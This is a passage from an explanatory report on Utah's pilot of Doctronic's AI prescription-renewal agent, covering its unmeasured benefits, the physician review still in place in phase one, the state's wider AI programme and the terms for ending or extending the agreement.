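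Doctronic can't prevent most of that harm, because people also stop taking medicines due to cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and even that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. An agent that renews prescriptions in minutes could still be a real help to a rural patient whose prescription has expired.

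The pilot has not yet measured that benefit. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal reports of advantages such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and it had postponed most measures of benefit until later phases. Phase one also can't show how fast automatic renewal would be, because a physician still has to approve every prescription.

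The state could compare how many days Doctronic patients and ordinary clinic patients go without their medicine. It would have to allow for differences between the two groups, because people who choose an online service may be younger, healthier or more organised.

### Where the pilot stands

In July, ABC News reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as in phase one. It is unclear whether phase two has since begun.

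It is also unclear why phase one has lasted so long. Fewer than 250 patients may have used the service, which would mean that demand was low and the published results cover very few people. Or Doctronic may have passed 250 patients, and the state may have kept the physicians' review in place until it had better evidence.

The state's wider programme has continued to grow. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

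Doctronic's original agreement runs for 12 months from its signing, so it ends around 24 October 2026 unless the state extends it. The company can request one extension of up to 12 months and must do so at least 30 days before the end date. When the pilot ends, Doctronic has 30 days to give the state a written report on the agent's use, including any harm to patients, complaints and legal action.
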